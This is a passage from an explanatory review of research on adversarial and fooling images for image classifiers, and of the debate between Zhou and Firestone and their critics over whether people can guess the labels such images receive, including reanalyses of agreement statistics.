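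*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the alterations aren't needed. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, had it label the training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test set. He also had a network trained on handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and those labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the first network, and that Ilyas and colleagues had found a special case of one network learning from another's mistakes.

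Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that a network can pass on only what it has learned, so the second network would do badly on real photographs if the first had used useless features. That seems right, and it makes Wallace's result less of a rival explanation than it first appears. Still, his experiment shows that good accuracy after training on a network's wrong labels does not by itself prove that small alterations carry useful features.

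*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gave the most direct counterexample. Nakkiran altered images so that they fooled one network while ten others of the same design still gave the correct label. The alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of them caused a newly trained network to make the same error, compared with 52.1% of standard alterations of the same size. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with fixed wrong labels, a network trained on his images scored 2.5% on real photographs, compared with 23.7% for one trained on images with standard alterations. His alterations exploit quirks, or bugs, in one network and contain little that helps to classify other images.

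Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed bugs don't exist, and the 2019 paper does allow for other causes in a footnote. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their view, because the images that failed to transfer were the ones that taught a new network nothing useful.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measures how common each kind is. The researchers ran images altered to fool one network through four more networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights. If the other networks responded to an altered image much as they did to the original, the researchers counted the alteration as a bug. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, many of the weakest alterations were bugs, while stronger ones mostly used features that the networks shared.

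The bugs, which were images built not to transfer, were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, they went back to their original label 85.7% of the time, while standard perturbed images kept their false label 95.1% of the time. Crawford and colleagues think there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds, and that their method may not work when training runs differ widely.

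Crawford and colleagues also re-examined a companion experiment from 2019, in which Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only robust features. Ordinary training on those images was supposed to produce a network that resists attack. In the re-run, a network trained this way got only 2.0% of images right under a fairly strong attack, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly against attacks. Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features had remained in the rebuilt images. There is still good evidence that networks use non-robust features, but separating them cleanly from the features people use has proved difficult.

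The non-robust features a classifier uses may not be entirely separate from the features people use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A person shown only that part might not be able to name it, even though it comes from the animal.

### From perturbed images to fooling images

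These experiments all start with a photograph and limit how much it can change. The search for a fooling image has neither constraint, so it can use robust features, non-robust features and bugs in any mixture. Applying the account to fooling images is therefore an inference, and it is better supported for patterned images than for static.

Patterned images often get the same labels from networks that weren't used to make them, which bugs in a single network would not explain. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a search against three networks of different designs at once, scoring each image by the networks' average confidence. After 4,000 generations, the average was at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 labels. An average that high requires at least 70% from every network, so the three must have a lot in common. One feature they share is the red stitching on the "baseball" image, which people use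 too, so it isn't non-robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. The size of the label's region and the behaviour of the logits do more to explain why stitching without a ball is enough for such high confidence.

In Wallace's clothing experiment, a network trained on digits labeled pictures of clothing, which are as foreign to it as fooling images, though they are neither patterns nor static. Those labels contained enough information about digits to train another network to over 91% accuracy. Labels for images far outside the training data can therefore follow from what a network learned from that data, even when the labels look absurd.

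For static, the account based on distance from the data has the most support. Gupta and colleagues infer from the success of their longer search that images classified with high confidence are common among noise. The inference is reasonable but somewhat loose, since a search guided by the classifier's scores can also find rare images.

It is unclear whether the static contains shared features or only quirks of AlexNet. The robin square kept its label on average over ten crops and mirrored copies, while Crawford and colleagues' bugs usually failed after changes of that kind. But the 2015 search had selected the square for its score on those same ten versions, so this is weak evidence that it isn't a bug. A better test would be to train several more copies of AlexNet from different starting weights and count how many also label the square a robin.

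## Can people guess the label the machine gave?

Zhou and Firestone showed online participants images that had fooled classifiers and asked them to guess which label the machine had given each one. The experiment resembled a transfer test, with people in place of the second network.

### The task

Zhou and Firestone call this a "machine-theory-of-mind" task, after psychologists' term for the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. Participants read about "a machine that can look at a picture and tell us what it is", which sometimes "gives surprising answers". They learned that the pictures they were about to see had produced such answers, and they had to "think like a machine" and click on the label the machine had given.

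The participants in all eight experiments came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The first seven experiments each used a new group of 200 people, and the last used a new group of 400. Zhou and Firestone dropped anyone who quit early, and anyone whose median response time was under a second, since those fast responders were probably just clicking through. That left between 161 and 195 people in each of the smaller groups and 368 in the large one. Every result also held up statistically with nobody dropped.

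The images in the 2019 study were made only to fool a machine, without human vision in mind. Zhou and Firestone argue that this should have "stacked the deck" against agreement between people and machines. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people sometimes mistook an altered picture of a dog for a cat when it appeared for 63 milliseconds, but those researchers had built a model of the human retina into the procedure that made the pictures.

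The argument is stronger for static than for patterned images, because the encoding used to make the patterned ones had already produced pictures on Picbreeder that look like objects.

### A choice of two labels

In Experiment 1, participants saw 48 indirectly encoded images that had fooled AlexNet. Under each image were two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. Participants chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time (95% confidence interval 72.9% to 75.5%), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

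Zhou and Firestone put more emphasis on two other figures: 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance, and agreement was above chance for 94% of the images. These percentages count people and images, not choices. A participant who picked AlexNet's label for 25 of the 48 images counts towards the 98% just as much as one who picked it for all 48. Likewise, an image counts towards the 94% even if only slightly more than half of the participants chose AlexNet's label for it. More than half did so for 45 images, and participants tended to prefer the random label for the other three.

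Zhou and Firestone count the participants who scored above chance because, they say, raw accuracy also depends on how hard people try and how long they look. This is reasonable for testing whether any agreement exists, but "98%" is easy to misread as near-perfect agreement. The baseline is also about 50%, since about half of the participants would have scored above chance by luck if everyone had guessed.

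| Experiment | Images | Options | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 patterned | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| 2 | The same 48 | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| 3a | The same 48 | All 48 labels, guessing the machine's | 88% | 79% |
| 3b | The same 48 | All 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 8 static | Eight images for one label | 81% | 100% |
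| 5 | 100 perturbed digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 73% |
| 6 | 22 perturbed photographs | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| 7 | 106 perturbed 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

The 2019 paper gives the average share of matching choices only for Experiment 1. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* later gave the averages for the other experiments, and most are much less striking than the figures in the table.

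Experiment 2 replaced the randomly chosen alternative label with AlexNet's second choice for each image, to make it harder to succeed on colour alone. Most participants still favoured AlexNet's first choice, and the group as a whole favoured it for 71% of the images. For the other 29%, or about 14 images, people showed no preference for AlexNet's first choice.

Zhou and Firestone also argue that the fall from 94% of images to 71% suggests people found AlexNet's second choices plausible too, so people and AlexNet may rank labels in a similar order. If the second choices had meant nothing to people, people should have rejected them as easily as random labels. This follows, but it doesn't require people and AlexNet to be very similar. AlexNet's second choice can be an object that resembles its first, as a pretzel resembles a bagel, and anyone who can see why the first label fits will then see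 some sense in the second.

### All 48 labels at once

ImageNet's full list of labels is far too long to show people, so Experiment 3a instead showed all 48 labels with every image. On average, someone guessing at random would match AlexNet on one image out of 48. Zhou and Firestone found that 88% of participants did better than chance.

The threshold for agreeing with the machine was low. According to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, participants counted as above chance if they chose the machine's label for only two of the 48 images, and half of those who did so for exactly one image counted as well. By this rule, 142 of the 161 participants agreed with the machine. An image needed only four votes for the machine's label to count as above chance, because 161 people guessing among 48 labels would give that label between three and four votes on average.

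Zhou and Firestone report another measure, on which a good result is less likely to occur by chance. For each image, they ranked the 48 labels by how many participants had chosen them. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% if the ranking had been random. This is good evidence that people choose the machine's label more often than most other labels. However, the measure describes the group's choices, and a label can be among the five most popular even when nine in ten participants chose a different one.

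Some of the 48 pictures are also fairly easy to recognise. The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) worked through the released data and found the most agreement in Experiment 3a on the images of a chain-link fence, a spotlight and a monarch butterfly. Nguyen and colleagues had already listed the fence and the butterfly among their recognisable images. Agreement on these two shows that AlexNet has learned something about how fences and butterflies look to people, but it doesn't test the claim that people can't recognise the images at all.

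In the earlier experiments, participants guessed the machine's label, whereas a classifier simply labels the image. Experiment 3b therefore dropped the story about the machine. New participants saw the same images and the same 48 labels, with the question "What is this?", and were asked to choose the label they would pick if they had to pick one. The results barely changed. Of the 174 participants, 156 agreed with AlexNet at above-chance rates, and the group as a whole did so on 81% of the images.

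Zhou and Firestone conclude that the agreement doesn't depend on the odd instruction to think like a machine. According to the blog post, the result could also mean that people in the other experiments ignored the instruction and picked the label that looked best to them. No experiment in the paper shows whether they did. If they did, the study is weak evidence that people understand machines, but it is still evidence that the labels people find most fitting overlap with AlexNet's. The second claim matters more to anyone who uses such networks as models of vision.

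### Matching static to photographs

Experiment 4 reversed the task, using eight directly encoded squares of static, including the robin square and one that the machine had labelled "centipede". All eight stayed on the screen, and each trial showed one label beside five ImageNet photographs of that object. Participants picked the square that best matched the label.

People matched each of the eight squares with its machine label more often than chance, and 81% of participants agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. For six of the eight, the machine's label was also the one people chose most often. All eight squares is 100%, but with so few images the confidence interval extends down to 63.1%. The above-chance matching is still the study's most surprising result, because the squares look like coloured specks with almost no structure. Zhou and Firestone mention that a small "object" is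 often visible near the middle on very close inspection.

The task was easier than labelling static would be, because participants saw photographs of robins beside the eight squares. They could compare colours, or the shape of the faint central patch, and choose the closest of eight poor matches. They could therefore match "robin" correctly without thinking that the square looked at all like a bird. The result does rule out the strongest version of the claim that the images are unrecognisable, which is that the static contains nothing people can use.

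Agreement also rose over the eight trials. The correlation between trial number and average agreement was 0.79, and participants did significantly better on the last trial than on the first. Zhou and Firestone suggest that familiarity helps and that training might make people better at deciphering such images.

The blog post suggests instead that participants improved by ruling out squares they had already used, since the same eight were always on display. After three correct matches, a participant who set those squares aside would have five left, and a guess would have a 20% chance of being right. Elimination may well explain the improvement, especially since the published procedure doesn't tell participants between trials whether they were right, which gives them little to learn from.

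But elimination can't explain all of the agreement. A person who matches eight labels to eight squares at random, using each square once, has a one-in-eight chance of being right on every trial, so ruling out squares only helps if some earlier matches were better than guesses. Agreement was also above chance from the start. The blog post's straight-line fit to the results rises from about 23% on the first trial, when there was nothing to eliminate, to about 35% on the last.

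Zhou and Firestone suggest that people's choices might even look confident if they were treated like a network's scores, by counting each choice as a vote and applying softmax to the totals. But softmax depends on the size of the gaps between the numbers, so the result changes if vote shares are used instead of counts. Suppose 50 of 167 people choose one option and the other 117 divide evenly among seven more. Softmax gives the leading option nearly 100% when applied to the counts, but only 15% when applied to the shares, which are about 30% for the leading option and 10% for each of the others. The comparison shows that a near-certain softmax figure can come from a modest preference, but it can't show how confident the participants were.

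### Perturbed digits, photographs and 3D objects

Experiments 5 to 7 used perturbed images. In Experiment 5, people saw digits that an attack had altered and chose which other digit LeNet had taken each one for. Experiment 6 used photographs with a patch of altered pixels in one corner. The makers of that attack had noted that the patch sometimes looks like a miniature of the target object. Experiment 7 showed three views of a computer-rendered object, such as an orange with a surface texture that made a network label it a power drill. In all three experiments, accuracy at picking the machine's label was above chance for most participants and most images, although *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* found that "8" was a very common answer in Experiment 5 whatever the target.

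### What Zhou and Firestone concluded

The paper's abstract ends by claiming that "Human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to machine (mis)classification". An earlier version, posted in September 2018, called intuition "a far more reliable guide" than people had imagined, and the published paper leaves out "far". The discussion section is more cautious, and infers from the agreement at least some similarity in the image features that people and machines prioritise, "or can prioritize", when they connect an image with a label.

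Zhou and Firestone's phrase "can prioritize" is weaker than a claim that people recognised the images in the ordinary way. They think it unlikely that most of the images quickly brought an object to mind without prompting, or that people could easily have named the machine's label without some idea of the options. They compare the images to a cloud that resembles a dog but doesn't appear to be a real one.

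They give three reasons why the results matter anyway. Labels and context also help people identify ordinary objects, particularly in blurred or damaged pictures, so it would be odd to forbid such help here. People who see a tampered image in real life will often know the possible answers, as with the number on a speed-limit sign. And psychologists separate quick recognition from slow reasoning in people, but it is hard to divide a classifier that way, so nobody can be sure that it recognises anything either.

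Zhou and Firestone admit that the last of these reasons also counts against their view. If a network has nothing that corresponds to the difference between recognising something and working it out, that is itself a large difference between the network and a person. The first two reasons are stronger, but they support only the limited conclusion that people can find a basis for the machine's label once they are shown it.

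Zhou and Firestone say that the three images in Experiment 1 whose labels people rejected come closer to the ideal of an adversarial image than the other 45, because people actively disagree with the machine about them. Zhou and Firestone could not tell beforehand which images these would be, so they recommend that researchers test adversarial images on people before calling them undecipherable.

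Zhou and Firestone expected their result to have limits. In one well-known example, a network labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon after tiny changes to every pixel. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in it, even in a forced choice. They attributed this partly to the limits of eyesight and screens, since some of the changes are too small to alter any pixel that a monitor displays. They proposed, as a general conjecture, that people can decipher visible noise that also fools other networks.

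Later work suggests that people may pick up more from subtle changes than this implies. Google DeepMind (2024) reported experiments in which perturbations designed to fool a network also systematically influenced human judgements. Such an influence can be much weaker than seeing what the network's label describes, and the experiments used altered photographs, so they are not direct evidence about noise images.

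### New participants, some of the same images

*Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, by the critics Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019), comes closest to repeating the fooling-image experiments. They recruited 200 people through another website, Prolific, and showed them ten of the 48 patterned images with a fixed list of ten labels. They also used ten static images and ten images made to fool a digit classifier. Despite the paper's title, average agreement was above chance for all three kinds of image, and highest for the patterned ones.

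In the new data, the share of participants who chose the machine's label varied widely by image. It ranged from 5% to 59% for the patterned images and from 3% to 53% for static, with chance at 10%. Participants also rated how sure they were of each choice, and their ratings were far below the networks' 99.6% confidence.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports a later experiment in which 100 people saw the same ten patterned images, each with the machine's label and three other labels chosen at random. They chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time, about twice the chance level of 25%. The result of Experiment 1 therefore seems to hold up with new people, at least when the other labels are random. The critics disagree with Zhou and Firestone about how strongly people's choices match the machine's and why.

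### Predicting mistakes on real photographs

If people's intuition is a guide to machine errors, it should also work on errors that nobody engineered. *When will AI misclassify?* (Nartker, Zhou and Firestone, 2023) tested this with natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that many networks get wrong. A network might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom. *Natural Adversarial Examples*, which introduced a collection of such photographs called ImageNet-A, reports that one network got only about 2% of them right.

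In the first of the 2023 study's five experiments, people correctly predicted which photographs a machine would get wrong. This might only show that people notice when a photograph is an unusual example of its kind, so experiments 2 to 4 tested whether they could also predict the wrong label, and they could. The first four experiments all offered two options. In the fifth, the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, which is closer to supervising a machine at work, and people could still anticipate the mistakes.

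*When will AI misclassify?* extends the 2019 findings to a more useful kind of image, but it doesn't strengthen the findings about static. People know what a straw umbrella and a broom are, and they can see that the two share a material and part of a shape. The confusion therefore makes sense to them, much as the red stitching explains the "baseball" image. Static contains no familiar object for a person to start from.

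In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict a classifier's labels for ordinary photographs and for photographs that mislead machines. To help them, some participants were shown example images, or maps marking the parts of a picture that mattered most to the classifier. Both kinds of help made people better at catching the classifier's errors. The researchers had found in earlier work that people tend to assume a machine decides as they do, which would explain why Zhou and Firestone's participants gave such similar results whether they were guessing the machine's answer or giving their own.

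## How strong is the agreement between people and machine?

In an experiment where people chose among 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with AlexNet more often than expected by chance. Across all participants, only 10% of choices matched AlexNet's label.

Zhou and Firestone released their data, so other researchers could recalculate the results. In the most detailed reanalysis, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers argue that readers can easily mistake a high count of people for a high level of agreement. Firestone disagreed with much of that paper in a signed review for the journal *eLife*.

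### What random clicking would score

In the 48-label task, people with at least two matches counted as agreeing with the machine, and so did half of the people with one match. Zhou and Firestone's methods section does not mention that half of the one-match group was counted.

The critics worked out what the measure would show if every participant were blindfolded. Each guess has a 1 in 48 chance of matching, so the probability of exactly *k* matches is

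$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

By this formula, 36.4% of people guessing at random would never match the machine, 37.2% would match it once and 26.4% would match it at least twice. Adding half of the 37.2% to the 26.4% gives 45%, which is the baseline for the 88%.

The gap between 45% and the published 88% is far too large to be luck, but a small amount of agreement would produce most of it. If everyone recognised the chain-link fence, one of the easiest images, and clicked at random on the other 47, about 63% of people would get at least one more match. Half of the remaining 37% would also count, so the measure would be 81%.

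None of the 335 participants in the two versions of the 48-label task chose AlexNet's label for at least half of the 48 images.

### Average agreement

The critics prefer mean agreement, the average share of trials on which people choose the machine's label. The table gives their figures for the fooling images. Neither paper reports the last column, which is calculated from the two columns before it.

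| Experiment | Choice | Mean agreement | Chance | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 0.48 |
| 2 | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 0.23 |
| 3a | 48 labels, guessing the machine's | 10.1% | 2.1% | 0.08 |
| 3b | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 0.08 |
| 4 | Eight static images for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% | 0.19 |

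If *a* is the mean agreement and *c* is the chance level, the corrected figure is

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 for random clicking and 1 for perfect agreement. It can be read as the share of trials on which people know the machine's label, if they guess blindly on the rest. To score 74.2% in Experiment 1, they would have to know the label on 48% of trials. In Experiment 3a they would have to know it on 8%, or about four of the 48 images.

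Real people can also rule out some labels without knowing which remaining one is right, and the corrected figure barely reflects this when the list is long. Someone who always narrowed the 48 labels to ten, including the machine's, and then guessed would score 10%, almost exactly the average in Experiment 3a. The corrected figure would again be 0.08, even though this person correctly rejected 38 labels every time. The fall from 0.48 to 0.08 therefore doesn't mean that people saw much less in the images when the list was longer.

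Dividing agreement by chance changes the order of the experiments. People chose the machine's label 4.9 times as often as expected by chance in Experiment 3a (the 48-label task), 2.3 times in Experiment 4 and 1.5 times in Experiment 1. Experiment 3a has the strongest result by this ratio but the weakest in the table. No single number allows a fair comparison between a task with two labels and one with 48.

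Among the experiments with perturbed images, the one with altered digits has the widest gap between the two kinds of measure. In it, 89% of people agreed with the classifier more often than chance, but mean agreement was only 16%, where chance was 11.1%. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.06, lower than for any of the fooling images. A very high share of people can score above chance when nearly everyone has the same slight tendency to agree with the classifier.

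### Differences between images

The 10% average in the 48-label task combines very different images. When participants were asked "What is this?", a majority gave the machine's label only for the chain-link fence. The critics say this picture hardly counts as a fooling image, because it keeps almost all the features of a real fence and their arrangement. A few such images raise the average, so the critics think the median image better represents typical agreement.

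The critics reported that agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. In his review, Firestone noted that agreement was numerically above chance for 39 images and below it for nine. The 21 therefore seem to be the images for which agreement was not statistically above chance, which is a weaker finding than "at or below chance". He also objected to calling the other 27 a "subset" that accounted for the agreement, because they are more than half of the images. The critics replied that 27 of 48 is a subset and kept their wording.

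The most popular human answer differed from AlexNet's label for 75% of the images when people guessed the machine's label, and for 79.2% when they gave their own. For most images, people's answers were spread fairly evenly over many labels. The critics judged the machine's label to be clearly the most common answer for only eight images.

On average, the machine's label was the ninth most popular of the 48 when people guessed the machine's answer, and the tenth when they gave their own. Both are much better than the average rank of 24.5 expected by chance. The ninth-place rank also helps to explain why agreement looked so much stronger in Experiment 1. The ninth most popular label is ahead of 39 of the other 47, so it will usually do well against one drawn at random, though it would rarely beat all of them.

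Zhou and Firestone found that the machine's label was among the five most popular for 63% of the images (about 30 of 48), and that its average rank was ninth. Together, these results are consistent with good agreement on many images and very little on the rest. If the label's average rank was third for those 30 images, it must have been about 19th for the other 18, which is not far from random.

The critics explain the differences by dividing the images into three groups. A very few, including the fence, have features that clearly identify the machine's label. Others have features that fit that label and several more, such as the repeating rectangles in the computer keyboard image. People looking at the image labelled "projector" might reject "monarch butterfly" without thinking of a projector. The remaining images have few or no features to guide people's choice. The pattern of answers fits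 this explanation, but choices from a fixed list of labels can't show what people were thinking. The critics' own experiments test the explanation by changing the labels and the images.

### The dispute in the published reviews

In 2019 Dujmović and colleagues called Zhou and Firestone's findings misleading, and in the manuscript they sent to *eLife* they called the method "statistically unsound". Three reviewers, including Firestone, asked them to moderate their language, and they withdrew that phrase. *eLife* published the main review comments and the replies with the paper. In the published paper, Dujmović and colleagues accept that counting people is a reasonable way to test whether agreement is above chance, and object only to using the count to measure how much agreement there is.

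Firestone made a similar distinction with an analogy about dieting. Suppose someone claims that a diet is totally ineffective. A researcher could test this by measuring the average weight loss or by counting how many people lost weight. The average might mislead if a few people lost a great deal while most gained a little. The count doesn't show how much anyone lost, but if 95% of dieters lost some weight, the diet can hardly be totally ineffective. Firestone argued that both measures are valid but that the count better suited the claim he and Zhou wanted to test.

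The analogy works well for people but less well for images, because a person's weight is a single quantity, while a person's score in the experiment adds up 48 separate judgements. A high count of people shows that most participants could match at least some of the images to the classifier's labels, but not that they could match most of them, which is why the results for each image matter.

Firestone also complained that the critics had concentrated on the 48-label task, which he and Zhou had designed to make agreement as difficult as possible and had called "taxing and unnatural" in their paper. People often answered within a few seconds, which he said was too little time to read all the labels. He therefore found low agreement unsurprising, and thought that 10% against a chance level of 2% was impressive.

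The critics replied that they had chosen the task because its results were the most impressive. They also thought it was the closest to AlexNet's own task of choosing among 1,000 labels, and that the single random foil in Experiment 1 might have inflated agreement. Both sides have a point. If people didn't read the whole list, some of the disagreement may come from haste, and the 10% could underestimate what they would do with more time. But a choice between two labels, one of them random, is weak evidence that people would pick the machine's label over its closest alternatives.

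Firestone mainly argued that above-chance agreement refutes the description of the images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". He quoted a message from Anh Nguyen, the first author of the 2015 paper, who had read the study and agreed that it "might have been an overstatement" to describe them that way. Nguyen added that he now had a stronger intuition that people can decipher adversarial images that are robust and transfer between models. This is a concession, but it comes from private correspondence, and the second part concerns only such images. Nguyen and colleagues had measured transfer for patterned images but not for static.

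The critics answered that they could judge only the published paper. In the sentence they quote from it, Nguyen and colleagues claim that it is *possible* to produce totally unrecognisable images, not that all their images are unrecognisable. On this reading, average agreement can't refute the claim, because one image in which people see nothing would make it true. The critics said the claim still holds because agreement on many images was at or below chance. But agreement below chance is weak evidence that people see nothing in an image, since they may see something that suggests another label.

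The two sides also disagree about what Zhou and Firestone concluded. Firestone said that their conclusions were modest and that his critics' figures supported them. He cited their statements that intuition is a more reliable guide than people had imagined and that people and machines share some meaningful similarity in the features they use. The critics pointed to stronger phrases in the same paper, including "surprisingly universal agreement" and the abstract's claim that human and machine classification are "robustly related". Zhou and Firestone had already softened the abstract before publication, changing the December 2018 manuscript's statement that intuition "is thus" a surprisingly reliable guide to say that it "may be" one.

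Firestone wrote that both sides believed people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, but the published text clearly favours the critics on this point. He cited a passage about people choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" because the image is golden. That passage introduces a worry that Experiment 2 was meant to test, and the paper concludes from the experiment that people "can appreciate deeper features". The evidence for this is fairly modest. People preferred AlexNet's first choice to its second on 61.6% of trials, or about 30 of the 48 images, where chance would give 24.

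### What each measure supports

Another measure counts only people with more matches than luck would plausibly produce. In the 48-label task, the threshold is four matches, which someone clicking at random would reach about 1.8% of the time. According to the reviews of *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, the critics' first manuscript reported that 57.76% of participants in Experiment 3a passed such a test, and described this as a drop from 88%. Firestone objected that the chance level had also fallen, from 45% to 5% or less, so the lower figure was if anything more impressive. He was right, and the critics deleted the comparison.

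*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* ran a similar test and got 47.4% for the same experiment. Its code seems to keep participants who clicked very fast, whom Zhou and Firestone dropped, and this probably explains most of the difference. The post found that 81.2% of people were reliably above chance in Experiment 1, 31.3% in Experiment 2 and 8.4% in the static experiment.

The people who didn't pass may still have had a weak preference for the machine's choice. In Experiment 2, a person needed 32 matches out of 48 to pass. If every participant had the same 61.6% chance of preferring AlexNet's first choice, only about 28% would be expected to pass, which is close to the actual 31.3%. The static experiment had only eight trials, and the post used a stricter test for it that required five matches, so very few people could be expected to pass.

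The main results for Experiment 3a look less contradictory when compared with the scores expected from random clicking, which are calculated from the number of labels and trials.

| Measure in Experiment 3a | Result | Random clicking |
|---|---|---|
| People counted as agreeing with the machine | 88% | 45% |
| People reliably above chance | 57.8% | 1.8% |
| Average share of matching choices | 10.1% | 2.1% |
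| Images with the machine's label in people's top five | 63% | 10.4% |
| Images with the machine's label as people's top choice | 25% | 2.1% |
| Average rank of the machine's label | 9th | 24.5 |

The result in every row is better than chance, so the labels people choose are related to the labels AlexNet gives. The first two rows are evidence that this is true of most participants, not just a perceptive few. No row is evidence that people usually choose AlexNet's label.

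Mean agreement is the right measure of how well one person's guess predicts a classifier's label. In the 48-label task, a randomly chosen person's guess would be wrong nine times out of ten. The group's most popular answer would be right for a quarter of the images. Both are better than chance, but a security team that relied on either would usually expect the wrong label.

The results for individual images are the most informative for comparing human and machine vision. A mean of 10% could come from four images that everyone recognises and 44 that nobody does, or from a slight preference for the machine's label on all 48. The first would suggest that people and AlexNet share a few categories, and the second that they share weak cues across many. The data fall between the two. Most people chose AlexNet's label for one image, and agreement was reliably above chance on 27.

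## Does the agreement survive closer alternatives and other images?

Most of the above-chance agreement so far comes from tasks in which the wrong labels belonged to other images, and from pictures that Nguyen and colleagues printed in their paper. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers suspected the results depended on both. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, they followed their reanalysis with five experiments that changed the wrong labels, the images, the training data and the number of networks fooled.

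Each experiment had 200 participants from Prolific. The table gives average agreement where it is reported in the paper or the authors' replies to reviewers. For two experiments it gives Cohen's *d* instead, which is the difference between the average score and chance, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| What the critics compared | Options | Chance | Result |
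|---|---|---|---|
| Random foils; foils that fit the picture | 4 labels | 25% | 49.8%; 28.5% |
| Image most like the label; image least like it | 4 labels | 25% | Above chance (*d* = 2.01); below chance (*d* = 0.99) |
| Digit images, patterned; digit images, static | 10 labels | 10% | 13.5%; 10.4% |
| New static for AlexNet; new static for ResNet-18 | 3 images | 33.3% | At chance; at chance |
| Images that fool at least 9 of 10 networks, with random foils; with foils that fit | 4 labels | 25% | Above chance (*d* = 1.87); below chance (*d* = 0.31) |

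Firestone's published review covers an earlier manuscript with four experiments. The critics later redid the second experiment and added a fifth, so some of his objections no longer apply.

### Foils that fit the picture

For ten of the 48 patterned images, the critics looked through ImageNet's labels and picked three foils that seemed to share a visible feature with the picture. The image labelled "volcano" contains a fluorescent orange curve, so its foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". One hundred people chose between each image's original label and these foils, while another hundred saw the same images with three foils drawn at random from the 48 labels.

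With random foils, people chose the machine's label for about five of the ten images. With foils that fit the images, they chose it for just under three, a small but statistically reliable difference from the two and a half expected by guessing (*d* = 0.30). The network was more than 99% confident in its label, even though its 999 alternatives included all of these foils. The critics conclude that features in the images let people narrow the choice to a group of labels but not to one.

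The ten images were not unusually hard. The critics picked them at random, then checked that none was as obvious as the chain-link fence. In Zhou and Firestone's 48-label data, agreement was above chance for nine of the ten. Average agreement across all ten was 7.9%, not significantly different from the 10.0% for the full set.

Firestone objected in the published reviews of *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointing out that agreement was still above chance and that he and Zhou had already found less agreement with AlexNet's second choice as the foil. The critics reply in the paper that AlexNet's second choice need not be the hardest foil for a person, since the network gives it less than 1% confidence. Their own foils lowered agreement much further.

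Firestone also called the design a kind of "double-dipping", because the critics have human eyes, picked the foils that looked right to them, and then found that other people agreed. The critics accepted this danger but said they had reduced it by leaving out foils related in meaning to the machine's label, such as "basketball" for the "baseball" image. That precaution does little about Firestone's worry, which concerned how well the foils fit by eye. He had complained that "basketball" was missing, because nobody would confuse the two balls visually and it would have been an easy foil to reject. The critics conceded that agreement might not be close to chance if people could choose among all 1,000 labels.

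The 28.5% agreement is also less damaging to Zhou and Firestone than its closeness to 25% suggests. If AlexNet's labels had nothing to do with what people see, people would usually choose one of the three foils, which were picked for their fit, and agreement would be well below 25%. Because it was slightly above 25%, the machine's label seems, on average, to fit these ten images about as well as labels that people picked by looking at them. This supports the critics' idea of a group of plausible labels, and also means that the machine's label is often in that group.

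### Another image for the same label

Some labels produced much more agreement than others, perhaps because AlexNet has learned a few categories in roughly the way people have. If so, the critics reasoned, any fooling image for one of those labels should produce about as much agreement as any other. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each label, so the critics could test this by swapping one for another.

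First, 100 people looked at all five images for each of the ten labels and chose which looked most and which looked least like the thing the label named. A new group of 100 then saw the ten images with the most votes for "most like", and another 100 saw the ten with the most votes for "least like". Both new groups labelled each image by choosing between the network's label and three others picked at random. The networks were equally confident in both sets of images.

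Agreement was far above chance for the first set and clearly below it for the second. Below-chance agreement with random foils means people preferred a random label to the machine's. In their replies to the reviewers, the critics report that agreement on "tile roof", for example, fell from 75% to about 17% when they used a different image with that label.

Firestone objected that the critics had picked the best and worst images themselves, which was true of the manuscript he read. All three reviewers had found the selection hard to understand and suggested polling people instead. The critics then ran the 100-person pre-study and got the same pattern. Firestone also argued that agreement was above chance when the two sets were combined. This probably still holds, because the published test statistics imply that agreement on the best images was further above chance than agreement on the worst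 was below it.

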